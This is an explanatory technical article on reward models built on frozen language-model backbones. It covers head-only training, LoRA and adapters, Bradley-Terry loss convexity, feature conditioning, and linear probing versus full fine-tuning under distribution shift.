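# Reward models with a frozen backbone: head-only training, adapters and LoRA

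## Reward models, backbones and heads

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. People can recognise one, but they work far too slowly to judge every response in a training run. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores instead.

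Most reward models have two parts. A large pretrained network, the backbone, turns the text into lists of numbers, and a small output layer, the head, turns one of those lists into the score. Training may change both parts, or it may leave the backbone unchanged ("frozen") and fit only the head. Fitting only the head takes much less compute, but whether it gives an equally good reward model depends on what information the backbone's numbers already contain.

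### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where the task was to summarise Reddit posts, the full reward was

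R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from π₀ into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The researchers had reason to worry about this drift, because only light optimisation against an early reward model gave summaries that human labelers liked better. Further optimisation made the summaries worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

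Best-of-N requires no training of the policy. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward model for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning. The model scores how well an answer fits the customs of the culture in which a social situation takes place. Another language model graded answers for 222 such situations from 1 to 5. A randomly chosen answer averaged 3.60, the best of 8 averaged 3.89 and the best of 16 averaged 3.92. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model raised the score of the policy, Qwen3-4B, from 3.27 to 3.69.

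A quicker check is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and a model can't reach 100% because people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

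### From a language model to a score

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer. That list is the token's hidden state, or feature vector, written h. In ordinary use one more layer converts the top hidden state into a number for each entry in the vocabulary, and from those numbers comes the next word. To build a reward model, engineers remove this word-prediction layer and attach one with a single output:

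r = w·h + b

The head multiplies each entry of h by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant bias b. OpenAI built the InstructGPT reward models this way, from a version of GPT-3 it had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The design has hardly changed since. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as the default, and Yuan and colleagues put the same linear head on two Qwen3 models and trained all the weights.

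Most reward models use a linear head, but some use a head with more than one layer. *OR Else* (2026) placed a small network of about a million weights on Llama-3.2-1B. A linear head on that model would have needed only 2,049 parameters, one for each of the 2,048 entries in the hidden state plus a bias. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, a two-layer head did best and a single linear layer did worst.

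A response of 300 tokens has 300 hidden states at each layer, but the head takes only one vector. Reward models usually use the last token's hidden state and discard the others. In these models, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) points out that the final position therefore gathers information from the entire response.

The main alternative to using the last token's hidden state is to average the hidden states over all the tokens. According to *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), the last token's state is sensitive to a wrong conclusion at the end of an answer but can miss an earlier flaw, while an average covers the whole answer but lets long, unremarkable passages dilute the signal. The paper compares the two methods on three backbones, with the same data and type of head. On RM-Bench, which tests pairwise accuracy, the last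 token scored higher with Phi-3.5-mini (58.0% against 54.7%), averaging scored higher with Qwen3-4B (69.4% against 67.6%), and both scored 67.3% with Qwen3-8B.

But Miao and colleagues also trained those backbones, so each network could learn to move useful information to the positions the head reads. A frozen backbone cannot adjust like that, so the choice of pooling (the step from many hidden states to one vector) probably matters more there. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) used best-of-N to pick safe answers from Llama2-7B, and the last token beat averaging in seven of eight comparisons. On one benchmark, averaging gave worse results than no selection at all. However, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) averages over the response's tokens on a frozen backbone and gets a competitive reward model.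 Nobody has found a pooling rule that holds across backbones and tasks.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Human judgments usually arrive as preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as better. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the better response wins:

P = e^(r_better) / (e^(r_better) + e^(r_worse)) = σ(r_better − r_worse)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

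loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Suppose a reward model gives the better response 1.2 and the worse one 0.2. The gap is 1.0, σ(1.0) is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. The first row of the table shows this pair, and the others show what happens when the scores change.

| Score of better response | Score of worse response | Gap | Probability | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
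| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 101.2 | 100.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which has magnitude 1 − σ(gap). Training therefore adjusts the weights most for pairs in the wrong order and very little for pairs with a wide, correct gap.

In the second row both scores are 100 higher and nothing else moves. This holds for any constant c, because (r_better + c) − (r_worse + c) = r_better − r_worse. For a linear head the consequence is concrete:

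(w·h_better + b) − (w·h_worse + b) = w·(h_better − h_worse) = w·d

The bias b cancels, so preference pairs carry no information about it. The loss depends on each pair only through the difference vector d, the hidden state of the better response minus that of the worse one. If the backbone is frozen, every d is fixed, and finding w is a convex problem.

The zero of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary, and developers who want a meaningful zero have to set it after training. The InstructGPT team chose the bias so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average before reinforcement learning began, and the summarisation researchers did the same with their reference summaries. Li and colleagues note that the free constant may also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. This does not affect best-of-N, since all N candidates share a prompt,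 but comparing a score of 0.8 on one prompt with a score of 0.6 on another is unsafe.

### What to train, and what each choice saves

Practitioners choose among roughly five options:

- Train the head alone on a frozen backbone, which for a linear head is called linear probing.
- Keep the backbone frozen but feed the head hidden states from many layers instead of one.
- Insert adapters, small trainable modules, between the frozen layers and train them together with the head.
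- Use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds to a frozen weight matrix a trainable product of two thin matrices.
- Train every weight in the backbone and the head, which is full fine-tuning.

Adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning all change the hidden states that reach the head. A head trained on a frozen backbone uses the backbone's hidden states unchanged, whether it takes them from one layer or many. Most of the differences in compute and memory follow from this.

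Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, divide training memory into the model's weights, the optimizer's running records, and the activations, which are the intermediate values computed as data passes through the network. Freezing weights mainly reduces the optimizer's share. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAFusion*, count 16 bytes for each trained weight, including its gradient and optimizer records, and 2 bytes for each frozen one. Llama-3.1-70B therefore needs about 1,120 GB with full fine-tuning and 142 GB with LoRA. By the same arithmetic, head-only training would need about 140 GB, only slightly less than LoRA, because the frozen weights must still be kept in memory.

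The main difference is in the activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes. To train a weight deep inside the network, the algorithm must carry the error back from the score through every layer above that weight, which requires stored activations. *LST* (2022) calculates that trainable modules inside the backbone can reduce this storage by at most about half, however small the modules are. Zheng and colleagues report that activations are often the largest of the three shares, and that LoRA still has to store them. Training only a head on top of the backbone requires no backward pass through the backbone, so the backbone can discard its activations as it runs.

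Freezing the backbone also reduces computation. Zheng and colleagues count six arithmetic operations per backbone weight per token when training includes a backward pass through the backbone, and two when it includes only a forward pass. Six is somewhat high for LoRA, which doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. *LoRA* (2021) attributes 25% faster training than full fine-tuning on GPT-3 to this saving.

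Keeping many reward models takes a lot of storage if each is fully fine-tuned, because each one is a new copy of the whole network. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A linear head with 2,048 weights takes up 4 KB at two bytes per weight, and any number of such heads can share one backbone.

Head-only training also lets a developer run each response through the backbone only once, because a frozen backbone always gives the same hidden state for the same text. The developer can save the hidden states to disk and train the head without loading the backbone again. This does not work with adapters or LoRA, because every update changes the hidden states and makes the saved ones out of date.

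Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, build a research workflow on stored embeddings. Their training set for one task covers 40,000 prompts with 10 responses each and stores 2,048 numbers per response, which takes about 1.6 GB at two bytes per number. Starting from these stored vectors, a small network took 28 seconds to train and evaluate on a CPU, while a two-billion-parameter model with LoRA took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. Caching also makes long searches practical. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, used cached features to train five linear heads under six settings each, with up to 600 passes over 18,800 responses per run.

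The saving applies to fixed text. When a policy writes new responses, each one needs its own pass through the backbone, unless its hidden states were kept from generation.

### Two things called a frozen backbone

Researchers use the phrase "frozen backbone" for two different objects, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

A frozen backbone can be a general pretrained model that has not been trained to score responses. Li and colleagues use the vision-language model Qwen3-VL this way, and *OR Else* uses Llama-3.2-1B. The head then has to rely on whatever information about response quality the backbone's earlier training left in the hidden states, and this signal may be weak. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. A linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5%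 of the time, and a small nonlinear network did so 64.9% of the time. The head in *OR Else* reached only 60 to 61%, even on its own training pairs.

"Frozen backbone" can also mean a model that was trained on preferences before being frozen. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 with LoRA and the Bradley-Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze both the original and the LoRA weights and fitted their linear heads on 9,400 of those pairs, which two other language models had graded. The second stage is head-only training in the strict sense, but the hidden states it uses come from the first stage, so a fair account of resource use or accuracy has to include both.

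The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp, because many "general" models are chat models that developers have already tuned on human preferences, though to write good answers rather than score them.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, give a rough measure of how much preference training adds. They froze each model and trained only a linear classifier on its end-token hidden state to predict six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness. On the easier version of the test, the chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2% accuracy, and two reward models from the same family averaged 77.9% and 79.6%. In the Mistral-7B family, the average rose more, from 68.5% for the chat model to 76.2% for a reward model, but accuracy on harmlessness fell from 68.6% to 67.3%. Preference training seems to make only some qualities easier to predict from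 the hidden states, probably depending on what the preference data covered.

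## Fitting a linear reward head: convexity and conditioning

When the backbone is frozen, whether it is a general model or one already trained on preferences, training the head involves only the fixed difference vectors d = h_better − h_worse and the head's weights w. Statisticians have been solving problems of this form for decades.

### From preference pairs to logistic regression

Written out, the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair, −log σ(w·d), is log(1 + e^(−w·d)). Averaging over the pairs and adding a penalty on large weights gives the full objective:

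L(w) = mean of log(1 + exp(−w·d)) + (λ/2)|w|²

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. The numbers are the entries of d, there is no constant term, and the outcome is always "yes" because the better response always comes first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the use of linear features in Bradley-Terry models to Springall in 1973, and the recasting as logistic regression to Böckenholt in 1988.

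The gradient is

∇L(w) = −mean of σ(−w·d) d + λw

The factor σ(−w·d) is the probability that the current head assigns to the wrong order. Each pair therefore moves w along its own d, by an amount proportional to that probability. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so λw equals the mean of σ(−w·d) d. Li and colleagues derive a version of this condition for their own head and conclude that the learned direction is an average of the difference vectors, each weighted by the probability the head still assigns to the wrong order. Two datasets that cover the same kinds of difference in different proportions will generally give different heads.

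The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, contains the curvature of the loss in every direction:

H(w) = mean of σ(w·d) σ(−w·d) d dᵀ + λI

Along a unit vector u, the curvature of the loss is the mean of σ(w·d) σ(−w·d) (u·d)², plus λ. Neither term can be negative, so the loss is convex, and any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. If λ is above zero, the curvature is at least λ everywhere, so the loss has exactly one minimiser, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to it from any starting point. Without a penalty, a minimiser may not be unique. If some direction u has u·d = 0 for every pair, moving w along u does not change the loss, so the resulting heads all fit the data equally well.

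The same matrix measures how much information the data contain about w. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the unpenalised version, summed over pairs, to choose which response pairs to send to human annotators. A pair contributes most when its two hidden states are far apart and the current head gives each response a near 50% chance of being preferred. The paper's Bayesian variant adds a multiple of the identity matrix so that the determinant cannot be zero, as λI does here.

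The guarantee of a single endpoint applies to this exact objective. Li and colleagues point out that their optimizer, AdamW, doesn't minimise a loss with a fixed quadratic penalty, so they measured where their heads ended up instead of deriving it. The choice among 540 optimizer settings changed their benchmark score by only 0.0003.

### What changes when the backbone moves too

Freezing the backbone matters for convexity, as we can see in a network with one backbone weight b and one head weight v. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is (vb − 1)². With b frozen, the curvature in v is 2b², which is never negative, so the problem is convex.

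When both weights are trained, the loss is not convex. It is zero at v = b = 1 and at v = b = −1, but 1 at the point halfway between them, v = b = 0, and a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. At v = b = 0 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. The curvature there is −2 in the direction where v and b increase together and +2 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases.

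Full fine-tuning multiplies head weights by backbone weights in the same way, through many more layers. LoRA also multiplies two thin matrices, and a two-layer head on a frozen backbone multiplies the weights of its layers, so convexity requires a linear head as well as frozen features. Joint training can still work without convexity, as it does for nearly all language models. But the result can depend on the starting point, and early gradients from an untrained head can distort good features.

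### Convex problems can still be slow

Convexity says nothing about how long gradient descent takes. That depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

Suppose a head has two weights and no penalty, and the two coordinates of d are uncorrelated across pairs, with mean squares of 100 and 1. At w = 0 every pair has σ(0)σ(0) = 1/4, so the curvatures are 25 and 0.25 and the condition number is 100. In a direction with curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηc. A step size above 2/25 makes the steep coordinate diverge. A step size of 1/25 removes the error in the steep coordinate in one step, but multiplies the error in the flat coordinate by 0.99, so reducing that error to 1% of its initial value takes about 458 steps. With the best constant step size, about 0.079, the same reduction still takes about 230 steps.

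Dividing the first coordinate by 10 makes both curvatures 0.25. A single step of size 4 then removes both errors.

These counts assume the loss is exactly quadratic, which is true only near the starting point, but the proportions carry over to real training. *Feature Whitening via Gradient Transformation for Improved Convergence* (Markovich-Golan, Battash and Bleiweiss, 2020) cites the general result for linear systems that convergence time is proportional to the condition number of the input covariance. The table applies the usual remedies to the two-weight example, with the step size in each row set to one divided by the largest curvature.

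| Difference coordinates | Curvatures at w = 0 | Condition number | Steps to shrink the slowest error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squares 100 and 1, uncorrelated | 25 and 0.25 | 100 | about 458 |
| The same, with penalty λ = 1 | 26 and 1.25 | 20.8 | about 93 |
| Rescaled to mean squares of 1, uncorrelated | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled to mean squares of 1, correlation 0.98 | 0.495 and 0.005 | 99 | about 454 |
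| The correlated pair after whitening | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Standardising divides each coordinate by its spread. This equalises the scales but doesn't remove correlations, so fitting is still almost as slow as before when two coordinates are nearly duplicates. Whitening equalises the scales and removes the correlations by multiplying every d by M^(−1/2), where M is the mean of d dᵀ.

A drawback of whitening is that it amplifies the directions in which the differences are smallest. Markovich-Golan and colleagues conjecture that these directions mostly contain noise, and they limit how much their method can amplify them. It is less clear that small differences are noise in a reward model, since a wrong digit in a long calculation may barely change the hidden state but still determine which answer is better.

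The penalty changes the solution as well as the speed of convergence. In the quadratic approximation, a weight in a direction with curvature c shrinks to c/(c + λ) of its unpenalised value. With λ = 1, the steep coordinate keeps 96% of its weight and the flat one keeps 20%. The head converges faster partly because it makes little use of the flat coordinate. If that coordinate held most of the information about quality, the gain in speed is not worth the loss of information. Standardising and whitening also change the effect of a given λ, since the penalty then applies to the rescaled weights, so a λ tuned before rescaling needs retuning.

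Newton's method is another option for a small head. It corrects for uneven curvature by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. This is practical for 2,048 weights because the Hessian has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 MB at four bytes each. It is infeasible for all the weights of a backbone with billions of them.

### Scaling the features is not scaling the differences

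The Hessian contains differences between hidden states, which can have very different scales from the hidden states themselves. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across all hidden states in the dataset may therefore not put the differences on a common scale.

Part of a hidden state reflects the prompt, which both responses share, and part reflects the response. For example, two coordinates might each have a variance of 100 across the dataset, with the prompt contributing 99 in the first and nothing in the second, and the response contributing the rest. Standardising gives both a variance of 1, but the prompt's contribution cancels in the difference d. If the response parts are independent within a pair, the mean squares of the standardised differences are 0.02 and 2, so the condition number is again 100. Dividing each coordinate by the root mean square of its differences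 fixes this.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, standardises the differences directly when it fits a Bradley-Terry model to features such as formatting. It takes each difference from response A to response B, regardless of which won. When every difference runs from the worse response to the better one, as here, a developer should divide by the spread but not subtract the mean, because the mean difference is a large part of what the head has to learn. Subtracting the mean from the hidden states has no effect on the differences, since the mean cancels.

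These scales are worth checking because the largest entries in a language model's activations can be thousands of times larger than the median. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 open models and recorded the largest entries. In Gemma-3-27B-it the largest was 696,320, in a vector whose median entry had a magnitude of 31.2. The figures were 17,664 and 3.14 in Qwen3-8B, and 122 and 2.2 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. These differences depend on model family, architecture and stage of training, not only on size. The outliers may also be avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimizer and that lacks the usual outliers.

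*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) connects these outliers to how the variance of hidden states is distributed across directions. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance at those depths. In models whose activations grow gradually, it takes hundreds of directions to account for a similar share. Llama-3-8B is in the gradual group, with maximum values of only 30 to 40 in its final layers.

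These figures do not determine a reward head's condition number. Chen and colleagues report peaks over all tokens and layers, while a head reads one layer, either at one position or averaged over positions. The outliers also tend to be constant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes them as concentrated at one token position and largely unchanging across inputs, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the affected token's hidden state keeps nearly the same direction and size from one input to another. A constant of any size cancels in d, so a developer who standardises the features may be dividing by a number that has little to do with how much two responses differ.

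Averaging hidden states over tokens can keep the constant from cancelling in the difference vector. Suppose one early token always has an entry of 17,664 and is included in the average. It adds 59 to the average for a 300-token text and 44 for a 400-token text, so the difference vector has an entry of about 15 that depends only on length. Averaging over only the response's tokens avoids this if the outlier is in the prompt. With stored hidden states, it takes little compute to check a given dataset by calculating the mean of d dᵀ and its eigenvalues.

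### When the head can fit every pair

The curvature of the loss also changes during training. The factor σ(w·d)σ(−w·d) is 0.25 when the gap between the two scores is zero, 0.045 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5, so the loss flattens as the head learns to rank the pairs correctly. If the pairs are linearly separable, which is common, and the loss has no regularization, it keeps flattening as the weights grow without bound.

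Without a penalty, the loss has no finite minimiser when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives w·d > 0 for every training pair. Doubling such a w doubles every gap and lowers every pair's loss. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the total loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

Pairs are almost always separable when the hidden state has more entries than there are pairs, because the vectors d are then generally linearly independent and some w satisfies w·d = 1 for all of them at once. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument for ordinary classification. The argument holds for any labels, since swapping "better" and "worse" in a pair only flips the sign of its d and leaves the vectors independent. A head with 2,048 weights can therefore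 fit 1,500 pairs perfectly even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the head has learned anything about quality. With tens of thousands of pairs and the same head, contradictory human judgments usually rule out separation, and a finite minimiser exists even without a penalty.

Although the weights grow without limit on separable data, their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution:

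minimise |w|² subject to w·d ≥ 1 for every pair

When a linear head can rank every training pair correctly, gradient descent without a penalty turns w towards the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given length of w. A pair's gap is w·d, where d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Once all gaps are large, each pair contributes roughly e^(−w·d) times d to the update, so the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate and w keeps turning towards their d. Many directions fit the training data, and some generalise badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds favour predictors with a large margin, which helps explain why an unpenalised fit often works on new data.

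Convergence is very slow. If every pair had d = 1, the single weight would grow at a rate of about e^(−w), so it would reach roughly 7 after a thousand steps of size one and 14 after a million. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed step size the gap between the margin and its limit can shrink as slowly as 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. In practice the developer stops training long before the limit, and the stopping time sets the scale of the rewards. This scale hardly matters for pairwise accuracy and best-of-N, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged. It does affect reinforcement learning, where doubling w has the same effect on the policy as halving β, the weight on the drift penalty.

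If the training data are separable, rescaling the features can change which response wins, whereas if a finite unpenalised minimiser exists, it changes the optimisation path but not the final scores. Suppose there is a single training pair with feature difference d = (2, 1). Gradient descent from zero moves the head along (2, 1), so a new pair with difference (1, −1) gets a score gap proportional to 2 − 1 = 1, and its first response wins. If the first coordinate is halved everywhere, the training difference becomes (1, 1) and the head points along (1, 1). The new pair's difference becomes (0.5, −1), so its gap is proportional to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the second response wins. With few pairs and many dimensions, the choice of scaling therefore partly determines the learned reward.

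The results above assume a fixed training set. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, study a linear classifier on fixed features that receives new examples at every step, with labels from an error-free linear rule. The weights again grow without bound, and the share of wrong predictions falls in proportion to t^(−1/3). Making the feature variances more uneven lengthened the early phase, but the error later fell at the predicted rate. They also trained a linear classifier on whitened features from a pretrained image model. The results were consistent with the predicted decay when the labels came from an artificial linear rule, but the error stopped falling much earlier with the images' real labels. Preference labels, on which people often disagree, probably behave more like the real image labels.

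### Razin and colleagues: what a head generalises from

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models often rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones, even though the two can share the same network, data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the head-only problem to explain this gap in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model is the kind described so far, with a linear head on hidden states. An implicit reward model has no head, and its reward is β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much more likely the trained language model π is to write the response y than the starting model π₀ was.

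The analysis freezes the hidden states. The explicit model then trains only its head, and the implicit model trains only the matrix that turns hidden states into next-token scores. After one gradient step of size η on a pair with difference d, the explicit reward of any other response, with hidden state h, changes by

η σ(−w·d) (h·d)

When a linear head is trained on a frozen backbone, an update changes the reward of a new response only through that response's hidden state. If the backbone gives a paraphrase nearly the same hidden state as the original, their rewards change by nearly the same amount. For the implicit model, the change depends on which tokens the responses have in common, and raising the reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning in different words.

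Their main theorem on this point adds two assumptions: every response in the training set is a single token, and both kinds of model can fit the training set perfectly. The step size must also be small relative to the largest hidden state. The training loss of both models then goes to zero. On pairs of tokens absent from training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout. Each training pair changes only the output matrix rows for its own two tokens, so two unseen tokens keep the equal rewards they started with. After enough steps, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly. This last result follows from applying the theorem of Soudry and colleagues to difference vectors.

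The theorem guarantees only that the explicit model's head will eventually rank new pairs at least as accurately as the maximum-margin direction does. If that direction ranks 55% of them correctly, the guaranteed accuracy is 55%. The direction's accuracy depends on the backbone, about which the theorem makes no assumptions.

Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, so they tested whether the explanation also holds when the backbone is not frozen. In a controlled test, they wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained on those, and evaluated on paraphrases. Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. When the researchers checked the theorem's condition, the maximum-margin direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97%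 for base models. With ordinary chat data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit models generalized better to paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit models did as well or better when the domain changed, such as from chat to mathematics or code. The advantage of reading hidden states seems to be specific to changes of wording.

### What the minimum cannot supply

Statistical guarantees for linear heads also depend on the features. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine many comparisons judged by an AI with a few judged by people. One of its error bounds covers a frozen transformer with a trained linear reward head. The bound has a term proportional to √(v/N), where N is the number of AI-labelled pairs and v is a complexity index that must be at least the rank of the mean of d dᵀ. This rank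 is the number of independent directions in which the differences vary. The matrix doesn't need full rank, and differences confined to 300 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space allow a smaller v and so a tighter bound.

This condition involves neither the number of backbone weights nor the condition number. The two-weight example shows why uneven scales need not hurt accuracy. The data determine the weight on the flat coordinate ten times less precisely, but that weight multiplies differences ten times smaller, so both coordinates add the same uncertainty to the score.

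But the bound assumes that the true difference in reward between two responses is a linear function of d, which convexity does not guarantee. In the one-weight network above, freezing b at 0 gives a convex problem in which every v has a loss of 1.

A more realistic failure comes from subtracting one response's features from the other's. Suppose half the prompts ask for a detailed answer and half for a brief one, and people prefer whichever response has the requested length. The backbone has one coordinate for the response's length and another for the requested length. The request coordinate is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The length coordinate is positive in half the difference vectors and negative by the same amounts in the other half. The unique minimiser of the penalised loss is therefore w = 0, which gives a loss of log 2 and an accuracy no better than guessing. If the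 backbone had a third coordinate for whether the length matches the request, a single weight on that coordinate would rank every pair correctly.

Convexity lets developers diagnose a poor fit in head-only training in a way they can't in joint training. Once the gradient is close to zero and the penalty is small, a bad starting point or a local minimum can't explain a poor fit to the training pairs. The cause is in the labels or the hidden states, so a developer who trusts the labels has to use a different layer, add more features or change the backbone.

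## Linear probing against full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts

Unfreezing the backbone lets a model fit training data that no linear head on the frozen features can fit, but it can also make the model worse on data unlike the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed this for image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, and the main accuracy argument for freezing comes from their result.

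### The ten shifts

Each experiment trained a classifier on one collection of images, then tested it on new images from the same collection (in-distribution) and on images of the same categories from a different source (out-of-distribution). Most of the backbones were MoCo-v2 networks, which learn from images without labels, or CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions.

For linear probing, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, which is a convex problem like fitting a reward head. For full fine-tuning, they attached a randomly initialized head and trained every weight. They chose the settings for both methods on in-distribution data and used the shifted data only for the final test.

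Full fine-tuning had higher average in-distribution accuracy than linear probing (85% against 83%) but lower average out-of-distribution accuracy (59% against 66%). The table lists the out-of-distribution results, with the largest drops in accuracy first.

| Training images | Test images | Backbone | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (DomainNet) | Photographs, paintings, clip art | CLIP | 79.7% | 55.5% | −24.2 |
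| ImageNet photographs | Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | CLIP | 70.6% | 52.4% | −18.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | Photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | CLIP | 45.7% | 27.8% | −17.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches | CLIP | 46.4% | 40.5% | −5.9 |
| Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP | 36.6% | 32.0% | −4.6 |
| Some kinds of bear and other animals (Living-17) | Other kinds of the same animals | MoCo-v2 | 82.2% | 77.8% | −4.4 |
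| CIFAR-10 | STL, a similar collection | MoCo-v2 | 85.1% | 82.4% | −2.7 |
| Some kinds of fruit, insect and so on (Entity-30) | Other kinds | MoCo-v2 | 63.2% | 60.7% | −2.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | A close replication of ImageNet | CLIP | 69.7% | 71.5% | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | A close replication of CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | 82.7% | 92.3% | +9.6 |

Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on eight of the ten shifts, but the average gap depends heavily on three shifts, all with CLIP backbones. Over the other seven, full fine-tuning trails by only 1.2 points on average, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Small training sets don't explain the effect, since the training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million.

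### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a process they call feature distortion. In their simplified model, the backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x into features Bx, and the head v turns the features into a prediction v·Bx. With squared error, a gradient step on one training example changes B in proportion to

(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ

where y is the correct answer. Multiplying this matrix by any input at right angles to x gives zero, so the step doesn't change that input's features. Over a whole training run, features change along the directions present in the training data and stay the same at right angles to all of them. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features. On an unfamiliar input, the head therefore applies weights fitted to the new features to features that are still the old ones.

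In a two-dimensional example, the prediction is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head's weight and b₁ and b₂ are the backbone's weights. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. These features are ideal because v = 2 gives the correct answer everywhere. The training data lie only on the first axis, at x = (1, 0) with the answer 2, and v starts at 0.

Linear probing leaves b₁ and b₂ at 1 and learns v = 2. It predicts 2 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

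Full fine-tuning minimises (vb₁ − 2)² over all three weights. With very small steps (gradient flow), the weights move at these rates:

- dv/dt = 2b₁(2 − vb₁)
- db₁/dt = 2v(2 − vb₁)
- db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 2, and solving the two equations gives v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The prediction at (1, 0) is correctly 2, but at (0, 1) it is vb₂ = 1.25 instead of 2.

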